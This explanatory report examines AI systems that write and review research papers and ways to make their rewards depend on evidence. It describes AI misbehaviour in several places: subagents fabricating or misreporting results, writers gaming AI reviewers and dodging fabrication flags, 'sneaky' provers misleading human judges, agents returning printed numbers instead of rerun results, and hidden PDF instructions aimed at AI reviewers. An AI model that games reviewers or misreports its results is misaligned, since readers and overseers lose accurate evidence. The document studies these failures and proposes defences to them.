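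Sakana AI and Intology avoided this problem by saying how many papers they submitted (three and one, respectively), but both chose those papers from a larger output. The workshop team says it wanted to know whether its system could produce at least one paper that survives review, and left the success rate for later. Human selection can also make the submitted papers more likely to be correct, if people check the code, or more appealing, if they choose the most coherent manuscript. A fairer test would be to submit a random sample of a system's papers and have separate experts audit the code behind each one.

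### Experts who knew the answer

Kirgis and colleagues, a group led from Princeton, asked the researchers behind two unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions for their research questions, gave the questions to an AI system, and had the same researchers grade the papers it wrote. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. The graders had spent months on the same problems, so they could judge much better than an ordinary reviewer whether the system had made progress. Because the submissions were unpublished, the system couldn't find the answers online.

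The system was Claude Opus 4.8 running in OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. For each question it had six days, $3,000 for model use and separate computing credits. People fixed a software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no help with the research. Before the runs, twelve of the project's collaborators guessed the chance of at least a weak accept, and their median guess was 30%.

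Both papers failed clearly. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper scored 2 and the data paper 1. The system had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and its first hypotheses resembled the authors' own. But it dropped those hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. In the data paper, it tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded it, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

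While it worked, the system received many AI reviews from outside reviewing tools and from a copy of the model that saw only the PDF. The copy never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The system responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, though the repeated feedback gave it plenty of opportunity to try to persuade the reviewers instead. It gave up its initial claims, which would have been easier to sell, when the evidence went against them. Kirgis and colleagues read its code and logs and found no case of it hiding or misrepresenting results to make a paper more attractive, although seven of eleven collaborators had expected it to cherry-pick. Subagents, the helper copies that did parts of the work, made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

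The caveats neither won approval nor made the papers sound. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, found it so "dense and heavily hedged" that it obscured what the system had done. The data paper still drew far too broad a conclusion. Honestly reporting weak experiments is better than inventing polished results, although neither answers the research question.

Several differences may explain why this system behaved so differently from the loops that raised AI reviewers' scores. Those loops gave the writer a list of edits that tend to please reviewers and usually kept the best-scoring version. This system had no such list, and its main agent had instructions to double-check the subagents' work. It also had real experiments, so it could respond to criticism honestly. Nobody trained it on the reviews, so we can't infer from this result what such training would have taught it. The system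 did show one small sign of motivated reading. In both runs, it gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool's recommendation to accept early drafts, and cited that recommendation in its final report.

The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the problem. But the AI reviewers, which had not worked on the question, raised many of the same objections, including that the data was hand-picked. They were milder than the graders, usually giving a weak reject, and mixed the most serious flaws in with minor ones. Kirgis and colleagues also point out that because both papers deserved rejection, we can't tell whether the AI reviewers recognized bad work or would have rejected any paper.

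The sample is even smaller than the workshop's. If half of a system's papers were good enough, two papers would still both fail a quarter of the time. In a repeat of the data question, GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software, produced work with similar weaknesses and also reported a negative result honestly. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is close. They have released the experts' reviews and the logs for the persona question so that others can check their interpretation. They haven't released the detailed logs for the data question because the original paper on it isn't public yet. They plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5, on more questions.

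## How closely AI reviewers stand in for human readers

A paper-writing model trained on an AI reviewer's scores can learn how people respond to papers only where the AI reviewer responds the same way. Elsewhere, it learns the preferences of that reviewer, or of language models in general, which human readers may not share. Human and AI review also overlap now, because AI writes some of the reviews that human reviewers submit.

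### AI reviews at conferences

A detector made by Pangram Labs classed 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026 (21%) as AI-generated. Baumann and colleagues used these labels in their study of AI reviewing. The detector seems to produce few false positives. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), it classed none of more than 10,000 reviews from 2022 as fully AI-generated, and only 12 as edited by AI. But few reviewers in 2022 used a chatbot to polish their sentences, so this check can't show how the detector handles a human opinion that a model has reworded.

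If the AI-generated reviews were spread randomly across papers with four reviews each, about 61% of papers received at least one. Authors who cared only about their ICLR scores would already have had some reason to write for language models.

AAAI, another large AI conference, officially added one clearly labeled AI review to each of 22,977 papers, alongside at least two human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The system checked each paper in five stages (story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance) and could run code and search the web. It cost less than a dollar per paper. Its reviews contained no scores or recommendations, so authors had no number to maximize.

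In a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria, with the biggest gap in finding technical errors (0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2). Participants also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their view of the paper.

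ICML 2026 had two policies for its reviewers. One banned language models entirely. The other, quoted in argmin's *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, let reviewers give a submission to a privacy-compliant model but did not let them delegate the assessment or the writing to it. To catch violations, the organizers hid instructions in the PDFs for AI systems to include telltale phrases, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*. They flagged about 1% of all reviews as breaking the ban. Many ICML reviewers are also authors, and the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because of violations by reviewers who had agreed to the ban.

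Such a trap catches only people who upload the PDF and leave the phrases in. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026) reports an anonymous survey with 1,486 responses. In it, 22.5% of reviewers who were banned from using language models said they had used one anyway, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it didn't allow.

ICML also randomly assigned the policies to a subset of papers and reviewers. The permissive policy made reviews 5.5% to 7% longer but had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence. This suggests that reviewers allowed some AI help still score papers much as other reviewers do. But the experiment only varied permission, and many reviewers ignored the rules, so the groups' actual AI use differed less than the policies imply.

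Two more experiments are under way, and neither seems to have published results yet. NeurIPS is randomly assigning volunteers to review unaided, with open-ended help from a language model, or with more structured help. Area chairs then assess the reviews without knowing which kind each one is. At EMNLP 2026, a language-processing conference, the University of Texas at Austin's *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026) aims to compare the usefulness and factual accuracy of AI reviews. Authors will rate these after the rebuttal period. Both experiments measure the quality of reviews, so even good results wouldn't show whether a paper revised to please an AI reviewer also pleases people.

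### Better reviews, different judgments

An AI reviewer could write better reviews than people do and still be a poor substitute for them as a source of reward. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid human experts. According to Times Higher Education's *AI article review ‘better than humans at their best’*, Claude Opus reviewed 124 papers that people had already reviewed, and GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair. Three former journal editors, who read ten of the pairs, preferred the AI review 87% of the time.

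King and Worthington cite two other comparisons with conflicting results. In a comparison of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, human reviewers made more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In a comparison of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

These results matter to an author who wants useful criticism. When a writing model is trained on an AI reviewer's scores, the main concern is whether those scores rise when a human reviewer's would.

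### How well the scores agree

Baumann and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.15 between AI and human scores, compared with 0.49 between AI reviewers. The AI reviewers were also much more generous, even though their prompt told them to keep "incredibly high standards". GPT's scores averaged 7.3 and Claude's 6.1, while human scores averaged 4.3. Generosity alone wouldn't change the ranking of drafts, so the low correlation is the bigger problem.

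Human scores are noisy, and noise lowers any correlation. Suppose every score reflects a paper's quality plus independent noise, and that AI scores correlate with quality at *a* and human scores at *h*. Two AI scores then correlate at *a*², two human scores at *h*², and an AI score and a human score at *ah*. If two AI scores correlate at 0.49, *a* is 0.70. For an AI score and a human score to correlate at 0.15, *h* must be about 0.21, so two human scores would correlate at only about 0.05.

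Human committees agree with each other more closely than that. The error rates from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment imply a correlation of 0.31 between the two committees' decisions. So noise alone doesn't explain the figures, and the AI reviewers appear to share something that human reviewers don't.

However, the correlations seem to come from the same 60 papers as the rewriting experiment. With a sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval around 0.15 runs from about −0.11 to 0.39. At the top of that range, noise could explain the whole result if people agreed with each other at only 0.31.

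Other studies found much better agreement. Yang and colleagues had their three AI reviewers score 64 papers from ICLR 2024 and 2025, and the scores had correlations of 0.58 to 0.61 with average human scores. They add that agreement is weaker when more of the papers are middling, as at a real conference. But the spread of the papers can't explain the whole difference, because the human scores would have to vary almost five times as much to raise a correlation from 0.15 to 0.59. The two studies also differed in their models, instructions and years. ICLR had put the reviews of the older papers online before these three models came out, so the models may have been trained on some of those reviews.

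Zeng and colleagues' ReviewRL, which was trained with human scores as part of its reward, reached a rank correlation of 0.63, while Baumann and colleagues prompted general-purpose models. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) also claim strong alignment with human scores for a system that has no special training and reads the paper several times. Agreement evidently depends a lot on the AI reviewer and on the measure used. A writing model rewarded by a reviewer like ReviewRL has a better chance of learning what people like than one rewarded by a chatbot with a short prompt.

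### Predicting the conference's decision

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well scores from reviews labeled as AI-generated and scores from other reviews predict acceptance. They used the average score from each kind of review for 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one of each.

The measure was AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. A score that does no better than chance has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1. Averages of human scores reached 0.822, and averages of AI scores reached 0.710.

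We would expect the human scores to predict the decisions well, because area chairs read them before deciding. The chairs also read the AI-generated reviews, which reviewers had submitted as their own, but the human average usually includes more reviews. If every paper had four reviews and the AI-generated ones were distributed at random, a paper with at least one would have about 1.4 of them and 2.6 human ones. Averaging more scores reduces noise and gives the average more weight with the chair, so some of the gap between 0.822 and 0.710 would exist even if AI and human reviewers were equally good.

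The detector classifies the text of a review, but a reviewer who had a model write the text may still have chosen the score. If so, 0.710 partly reflects human judgment, and a fully automatic score might do worse.

Scores that the committee never saw avoid both problems. The AI Scientist's Automated Reviewer produced such scores, which matched ICLR's decisions about as well as one human committee's decisions matched the other's at NeurIPS 2021. By that test, an AI reviewer can be about as informative as people, though it makes different mistakes.

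### Errors that AI reviewers share

AI reviewers' mistakes aren't necessarily worse than human reviewers' just because they are different. Baumann and colleagues point out that nobody has a true measure of a paper's quality, so low agreement with human reviewers can't show that the AI reviewers are wrong. They criticize AI reviewers for making the same mistakes as one another.

If each reviewer's score is off by about one point and the errors are independent, the average of four reviewers is off by about 0.5. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average is off by 0.79, and even a hundred reviewers would only reduce that to 0.71. Shared errors also make a weakness easier to exploit, because an edit that fools one reviewer will often fool the next. Human reviewers' blind spots vary more than AI reviewers' do, so a writer would have to find several.

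AI reviewers also write more similar reviews than human reviewers do. On a measure of text similarity where 1 means identical, human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.811 and AI reviews 0.882. The AI reviewers also repeated themselves across unrelated papers. The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%. All the AI reviewers had the same prompt, which probably made their reviews more alike than they would be in practice. Among real ICLR reviews, the similarity between reviews of different papers was 0.486 for AI-generated reviews and 0.467 for the rest, a much smaller difference.

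Similar wording makes reviewers predictable, even though it doesn't prove that they hold the same opinion. If a reviewer will ask how sensitive the method is, whatever the method, the writer can learn to include a paragraph on sensitivity in every paper out of habit, without a model of the audience.

### A model's preference for its own style

Baumann's and Yang's teams both cite earlier work that found language models can recognize their own text and tend to prefer it. An AI writer built on the same model as its reviewer may therefore have an advantage that it would not have with human readers.

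Yang and colleagues' test of carry-over gives some idea of the size of this effect. All three AI reviewers scored papers that had been through the eight-round loop with one of them.

| Model that guided the revision and wrote it | Gain from Sonnet 4 | Gain from Sonnet 4.5 | Gain from GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | +2.27 | +1.07 | +0.53 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +1.93 | +1.20 | +0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | +0.93 | +0.13 | +0.80 |

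The Claude reviewers raised their scores by an average of 1.74 points for papers revised with their own feedback, 1.50 with the other Claude model's, and 0.53 with GPT-5 mini's. The other Claude model's feedback therefore produced 86% of the gain that their own did, and GPT-5 mini's produced 30%. GPT-5 mini raised its scores by 0.60 points for papers revised by Claude models, three-quarters of the increase it gave its own. These figures may rest on only five papers, and GPT-5 mini may be the weakest writer of the three.

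During the search, the same model always wrote the revision and reviewed it, so we can't tell whether the extra gain when that model also gives the final score comes from learning the reviewer's preferences or from the reviewer scoring its own prose higher. To separate these, a researcher could have one model revise a paper twice, each time with feedback from a different reviewer, and have both reviewers score both versions. Any extra gain from the reviewer that gave the feedback would then have to come from that feedback, since the same model wrote both versions.

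Favoritism is harder to establish in conference data. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, examined more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML and at first found an apparent systematic interaction between AI-assisted reviews and AI-assisted papers. Such a pattern can arise even if no reviewer responds to an AI style, provided that AI-assisted papers are weaker on average and AI-assisted reviews are more lenient toward weak papers.

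### From AI reviewers to people

Persuasion that transfers from one language model to another may not transfer to a person, but there is good reason to expect some to, because AI reviewers learn from people. Wu and colleagues describe OpenReviewer, a model trained on 79,000 expert reviews, and CycleReviewer was similarly trained on ICLR reviews. Models trained this way learn whatever predicts a human verdict, including features of a paper that shouldn't matter.

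In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026) changed the information about a paper's authors and found that AI reviews consistently favored highly ranked institutions. King and Worthington describe such biases as learned from human training data. That seems plausible, and models could learn a preference for confident prose from people in the same way.

An AI reviewer trained to predict human scores mostly learns what human reviewers have in common, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. A writing model trained on its scores could pick up a style most people like and learn nothing about how readers differ.

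By contrast, the low correlation found by Baumann and colleagues suggests that much of what a writer learns from a general-purpose model applies only to models. But all the correlations above are across different papers, while a writer produces different versions of one paper. An AI reviewer and a person might agree that a careful study is better than a careless one but disagree about whether a bolder abstract improves either.

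For a writer that selects among ordinary drafts, and if the scores are roughly normal, the expected gain with people is

human gain = *r* × (human spread / AI spread) × AI gain

where the spreads are the standard deviations of the two kinds of score across drafts, and *r* is their correlation, also across drafts. With equal spreads, a one-point gain from the AI reviewer brings 0.15 points from people if *r* is 0.15 and 0.60 if it is 0.60. Neither number is a measurement of *r* for drafts, which could be higher, lower or negative.

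Heavy optimization can also produce papers unlike any in these comparisons, so agreement between AI and human reviewers on ordinary papers is weak evidence that they would agree on heavily optimized ones. Human experts scored CycleResearcher's selected drafts about two points lower than CycleReviewer typically did. But experts usually preferred the revisions in Zhao and colleagues' APRES study to the originals. These findings are compatible if optimization makes papers somewhat more appealing to people and much more appealing to AI reviewers.

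Yang and colleagues didn't ask people to score their revised papers, so APRES is the better evidence that some of the gain carries over to human readers. But it doesn't show how much of that gain comes from the AI reviewer's scores. A capable model might have pleased the experts just as well by polishing each paper once without those scores.

A direct test would need three versions of each paper: the original, one that a model edited without feedback, and one that the same model optimized against an AI reviewer. Experts would score all three without knowing which was which. If they scored the optimized version no higher than the edited one, the feedback would have taught the model what the AI reviewer prefers but not what people prefer.

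Conferences could run something similar at scale. Before its 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors AI feedback on about 4,500 papers, and reviewers never saw that feedback. A conference could give such feedback to a random half of the authors who asked for it, then compare the reviewers' scores for the two groups to see whether it helped. But authors can respond to feedback by running new experiments, so someone would still have to check what they changed.

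An AI writer optimized for AI reviewers could gain a little at today's conferences even if human reviewers scored its papers no higher. Suppose AI reviewers it wasn't optimized for score its papers 0.88 points higher, the average in Yang and colleagues' table. If AI reviewers supply 21% of the scores, its average score rises by about 0.18 points.

### Looking inside the writer

An AI writer that has memorized a style can earn the same score as one that has learned to model its readers, so researchers can't tell from scores what the writer represents about its readers. They can look for the difference in the model's internal activity.

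The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. A researcher would record the writing model's activity as it writes for different readers, then train the probe to predict, for example, whether the reader is a theorist or an engineer. If the probe also works for papers on new subjects, the model holds that information in a reusable form. The model may still not use the information when it writes, so the researcher would then change the activity until the probe predicts a different reader, and check whether the text changes to match.

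The refusal experiment in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* shows that this kind of intervention can work when a model is talking to a user, but it doesn't show whether training on review scores creates or strengthens a representation of the reader.

To test whether training teaches a paper writer to use a belief about its reader, a researcher would compare the writer before and after training, using a probe that reads the model's internal activity for whether the reader will open the appendix. If the probe worked no better after training, that would suggest training had mostly added habits. If it worked much better, and changing that activity moved failed experiments in or out of the appendix, the writer would have learned to use such a belief.

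Researchers could use the same method to distinguish learning about people from learning about a scoring model. They would train the probe while the writer addresses AI reviewers, then test it while the writer addresses human readers. If the probe still worked, and the same change in activity had the same effect on the text, the writer would be using one representation for both audiences. If the probe failed, the writer had probably learned something more specific to AI reviewers, although a failure can also mean that the information is in a form the probe can't detect.

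The prompt shouldn't name the kind of reader, because the probe may then detect only that word. Williams and colleagues faced a similar problem with their simulated users, and in one version they gave both kinds of user identical opening messages. For a model that writes papers, the clues about the reader could come from that reader's past reviews. CycleResearcher would be a poor first model to test, because its training gave it no readers to tell apart.

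## Rewards and checks that depend on the evidence

A developer can reduce the reward for persuasion without knowing whether the writer models its readers, by basing approval on something that wording doesn't change, such as the result of rerunning an experiment or checking a proof. Baumann and colleagues make it a precondition for automated reviewing that nobody can easily raise a paper's score without improving its science. None of the designs that developers and conferences have tried fully achieves this, but some limit persuasion much more than others.

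### Asking the reviewer to look for fabrication

The easiest design to implement adds an instruction to the AI reviewer's prompt. Jiang and colleagues tried this on their set of 50 real and 50 fabricated papers. Besides writing its usual review, each AI reviewer had to label the paper as supported or as a fabrication risk and quote lines as evidence.

| | Usual review | Review with a fabrication check |
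|---|---|---|
| At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern | 57.3% | 86.0% |
| Accepted at 7 | 28.0% | 44.0% |
| Accepted at 6.667 | 37.0% | 58.0% |

Almost all the new warnings came from o3. Jiang and colleagues don't say how many of the accepted papers were fabricated, so some of the additional acceptances may have been deserved. But only 14 of the 100 papers had no warning, so at least 30 of the 44 accepted at the higher threshold had one.

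The labels weren't reliable either. o3's were right for 67% of papers, compared with 50% for guessing. It caught 81.6% of the fabricated papers but also flagged 44.9% of the real ones. When labeling was its only task, it caught 98% and flagged 84% of the real papers. The other two models stayed close to chance. (Newer models may do better.)

A reward based only on the score doesn't include such warnings, so a developer would have to subtract a penalty whenever the reviewer flags a paper. Suppose an invented table adds one point to the score. At o3's error rates, fabrication raises the chance of a flag by 36.7 percentage points, so the penalty would have to exceed 1/0.367, or about 2.7 points, for inventing the table to lower the expected reward.

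Jiang and colleagues propose that conferences accept a flagged paper only if a senior reviewer overrides the flag. This would be a lot of work with o3, which would flag about 41 of the fabricated papers and 427 honest ones if 50 of 1,000 submissions were fabricated. Jiang and colleagues also warn that false flags may disproportionately affect people with an unusual writing style, including non-native English speakers. They want conferences to treat a flag as a reason for further checking and to let authors appeal.

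A writer can avoid even a large penalty, because the flag depends on the same text as the score. For example, the writer could learn to invent a 2% improvement instead of a 20% one.

### Rerunning the code

A reviewer that runs the authors' code has evidence that isn't in the PDF. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* calls for reviewers of this kind, and several now exist. *FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that lists a paper's checkable claims and compares them with earlier literature, the derivations, the experimental design and the code. If settling a claim requires running the code, an agent runs it in an isolated environment. The agent has up to three rounds to repair problems such as file paths or software versions, but it may not alter the experiment. The result counts as evidence only if the dataset, metric and model match those in the claim.

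The system then labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned (meaning the authors might be able to explain the problem) or unverified. Yue and colleagues compared its labels with those of human annotators on 300 papers, 52 of them AI-generated:

| System | Flawed or questioned claims it called supported | Supported claims it called supported | Labels matching the annotators' |
|---|---|---|---|
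| One model call, with no code run | 29.6% | 76.8% | 56.9% |
| Claude Code | 16.8% | 80.4% | 71.5% |
| Codex | 15.3% | 81.7% | 72.8% |
| FactReview | 6.8% | 77.6% | 79.2% |

The general-purpose coding agents Claude Code and Codex had the same instructions as FactReview and could also run code, so running code doesn't explain all of FactReview's advantage. Checking claims against the literature raised the share of problems FactReview found by 14.6 percentage points.

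Each system could use up to 60 minutes and 10 million tokens per paper. Because training is expensive, FactReview repeats it only for a paper's central claims, and only when the budget allows. For other claims, it evaluates the authors' finished model or reanalyzes their results, but neither check can show that they trained the model as they describe. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers found 9.4 problems per paper with FactReview's reports and 5.6 without them, and took about a quarter of the time when they had the reports.

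The 6.8% error rate comes from papers that nobody had optimized against FactReview. If its mistakes were independent, a writer that tried ten flawed claims would get at least one labeled as supported about half the time (1 − 0.932¹⁰ = 0.51). Training on those labels would reinforce whatever got that claim labeled as supported.

The STAI-X 2026 conference tried something similar, with real consequences for authors. It audited 36 accepted papers before publishing them, as Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) report in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*. Authors filled in a checklist stating which tables and figures their code should reproduce, how closely, and what might prevent it. An AI agent then examined and ran the code, and people decided which problems to raise.

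The agent checked 133 tables and figures, and 85 of those checks failed. In 68 of the failed cases, it judged that the authors didn't need to act. A check can fail for an innocent reason, such as private data or an experiment too long to repeat. The other 17 cases needed a clarification or repair, and so did 3 of the 48 successful checks. The conference raised 20 issues across ten papers and eventually closed all of them, though it never confirmed full reproduction in some cases. An unresolved issue would have kept a paper out of the proceedings, so these concerns had to affect the outcome, unlike the warnings in the fabrication experiment.

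Whether a result reproduces would make a poor reward by itself, because it would have penalized 68 of the 133 results, just over half, for failures that called for no correction. Someone has to interpret each failure, and the authors' explanations have some influence on that judgment. When Dong and colleagues repeated audits with blank checklists, the agent sometimes inspected different code and made different requests. They also cite a test of an AI assistant that evaluates the NeurIPS checklist, where rewriting authors' explanations produced more favorable evaluations of unchanged manuscripts. A writer could therefore learn to give convincing reasons why nobody can rerun its experiments.

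The checking agent can also make mistakes. Dong and colleagues describe a benchmark in which agents sometimes returned the numbers printed in the paper when missing materials prevented a rerun. They also mention a reproduction project at ICML 2026 that withdrew a claim against a paper after finding it had compared running times in different units.

Rerunning a paper's code perfectly can still repeat an error. For example, rerunning the code of The AI Scientist's workshop paper would reproduce the overlap between its training and test data. A rerun also wouldn't reveal experiments that the authors left out. In the five-dataset example, a writer could submit working code for the three successes without mentioning the two failures. The developer of an automated writer can prevent this more easily than a conference can, by having the computing platform record every experiment in a log that the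 writer can't edit. A checker would then compare the paper with the full log.

### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics allows a stricter check. A proof assistant such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. Style doesn't affect the result, and an impatient reviewer can't let a gap through.

Without such a check, AI-written proofs can be convincing but wrong. In February 2026, mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deepthink confidently produced proofs for all ten, and experts found that two were correct.

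On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It also revised 14 others. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts.

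A Lean proof that followed the written argument would have exposed the sign error. But Lean checks a proof only against its formal statement, which may be weaker than the claim in the paper. For example, an abstract might state a theorem about all neural networks while the formal version covers only networks with a single layer. Lean would accept a correct proof of the narrower theorem, and a reader who saw only that the proof had passed could easily believe the broader one. If the formal assumptions contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to compare the formal definitions and assumptions with the paper's claim.

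The written proof can also differ from the formal one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the theorem that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 when x ≥ −1.

Researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factors the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while the original expression equals 1. The model found the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. Lean confirmed the theorem, which is true, but the submitted argument is still wrong.

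Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the solution OpenAI announced in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. One estimate in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and proof in Lean. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. In Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen says he thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

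A formal proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or important. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts related to his field. He found seven relevant, and only one had been checked in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Other mathematicians suspected that OpenAI's model had posed some of the problems itself, but the company hasn't confirmed this. A system that chooses its own problems can look more capable by choosing ones that sound hard but aren't.

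The number of failures matters for the same reason. OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model couldn't solve. Without them, readers can't judge which kinds of problem the model is good at.

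Some of the manuscripts were too poorly written to persuade anyone. A mathematician at New York University called some of them AI garbage and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. If the proofs are correct, good evidence is getting less approval than it deserves, which is the opposite of the problem with a polished fabrication. A reward based only on Lean wouldn't fix this, because Lean doesn't check how well a paper is written.

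Formalizing a proof takes extra computing time. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17, about a fifth more, to formalize and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The greater burden may fall on the experts who have to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. If they write and fix the statement before the system starts looking for a proof, the system can't earn its reward by proving something easier. But this works only for claims that have a formal proof, and most machine-learning papers report experiments.

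### Training against a checker or an opponent

Developers can also train a writer to produce arguments that a less capable reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school mathematics. They trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model wrote the solutions and was rewarded when the verifier accepted a correct one in its "helpful" role or an incorrect one in its "sneaky" role. Over several rounds, the verifier got better at rejecting the sneaky solutions, so the helpful ones had to be clear enough for it to tell them apart.

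People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful solutions, but they got worse at judging the sneaky ones. No person had taken part in this training, so both the clarity and the deception learned from a small AI verifier carried over to human readers. This is more direct evidence than the paper-rewriting experiments give that a writer can learn to mislead people by practicing on a model, at least with short mathematical arguments.

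The verifier learned to recognize correct solutions by training on problems with known answers. For research papers, developers could train one on experiments with planted effects, or on old papers whose errors have since been found, but it might miss new kinds of error. The method also gives somewhat lower accuracy than training only for correct answers.

Debate relies on an opponent instead. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two language models argued for different answers to questions about a passage. Only the debaters could read the passage, but software marked the quotations that really came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor a debate. For AI judges, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76%. Choosing more persuasive arguments for the debaters made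 the judges more accurate.

Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, with questions from the same collection, had the opposite result, but there a single model argued for its own answer. With an opponent, a false claim is risky because the other side has a reason to expose it. Suppose the claim earns g points if nobody exposes it and costs L points if the opponent does, which happens with probability p. Making the claim pays only if

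(1 − p)g > pL

so it stops paying once p is greater than g/(g + L). If exposure costs three times as much as the claim could gain, the opponent needs to expose it only a quarter of the time.

If the opponent has only the PDF, p, the chance that it exposes an invented table, is close to zero, and no realistic penalty would make up for that. The opponent needs the code and the experiment logs, and the judge needs a way to confirm what the opponent reports from them. Marked quotations gave the judge a way to do this in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

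Later results were more modest. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat having a single model argue for an assigned answer. It also beat having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a passage the judge couldn't see, but on other tasks the results were mixed. An opponent may be unable to point to the mistake in a long argument, even if it is confident that there is one. Because the opponent is rewarded for persuading the judge, it also has an incentive to exaggerate harmless problems. Debate takes more computing and more of the judge's time than a single review.

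### Taking the writing away

In a more radical design, the system returns only data, predictions or proofs, and people write the papers. Kumar and Garrabrant's case against human models supports this design, since a system that never addresses readers gains less from learning about them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world from observations instead of acting to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with explicit estimates of uncertainty. The proposal is about AI safety in general, not publishing, and they hadn't yet shown that it works at scale. But it fits research well, because later observations can test a prediction regardless of how well it's worded.

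In the five-dataset example, the system might state the probability, r, that the method will help on a sixth dataset. Someone then runs the experiment and gives the system a penalty of (1 − r)² if the method helps and r² if it doesn't. If the true chance is 60%, the expected penalty is

0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r²

which is lowest at r = 0.6. An honest answer has an expected penalty of 0.24, while an overconfident 0.9 has one of 0.33. Exaggeration therefore lowers the reward, provided that somebody else picks the dataset and runs the test correctly. The cost is a new experiment for every prediction that counts toward training, and for some questions the answer may take years.

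This reward can't teach the system which questions are worth asking. People have to choose the questions, interpret the answers and write the paper, and they also want reviewers to approve. They could still put the two failed datasets in an appendix, but the results would come from a system that wasn't rewarded for making them look good.

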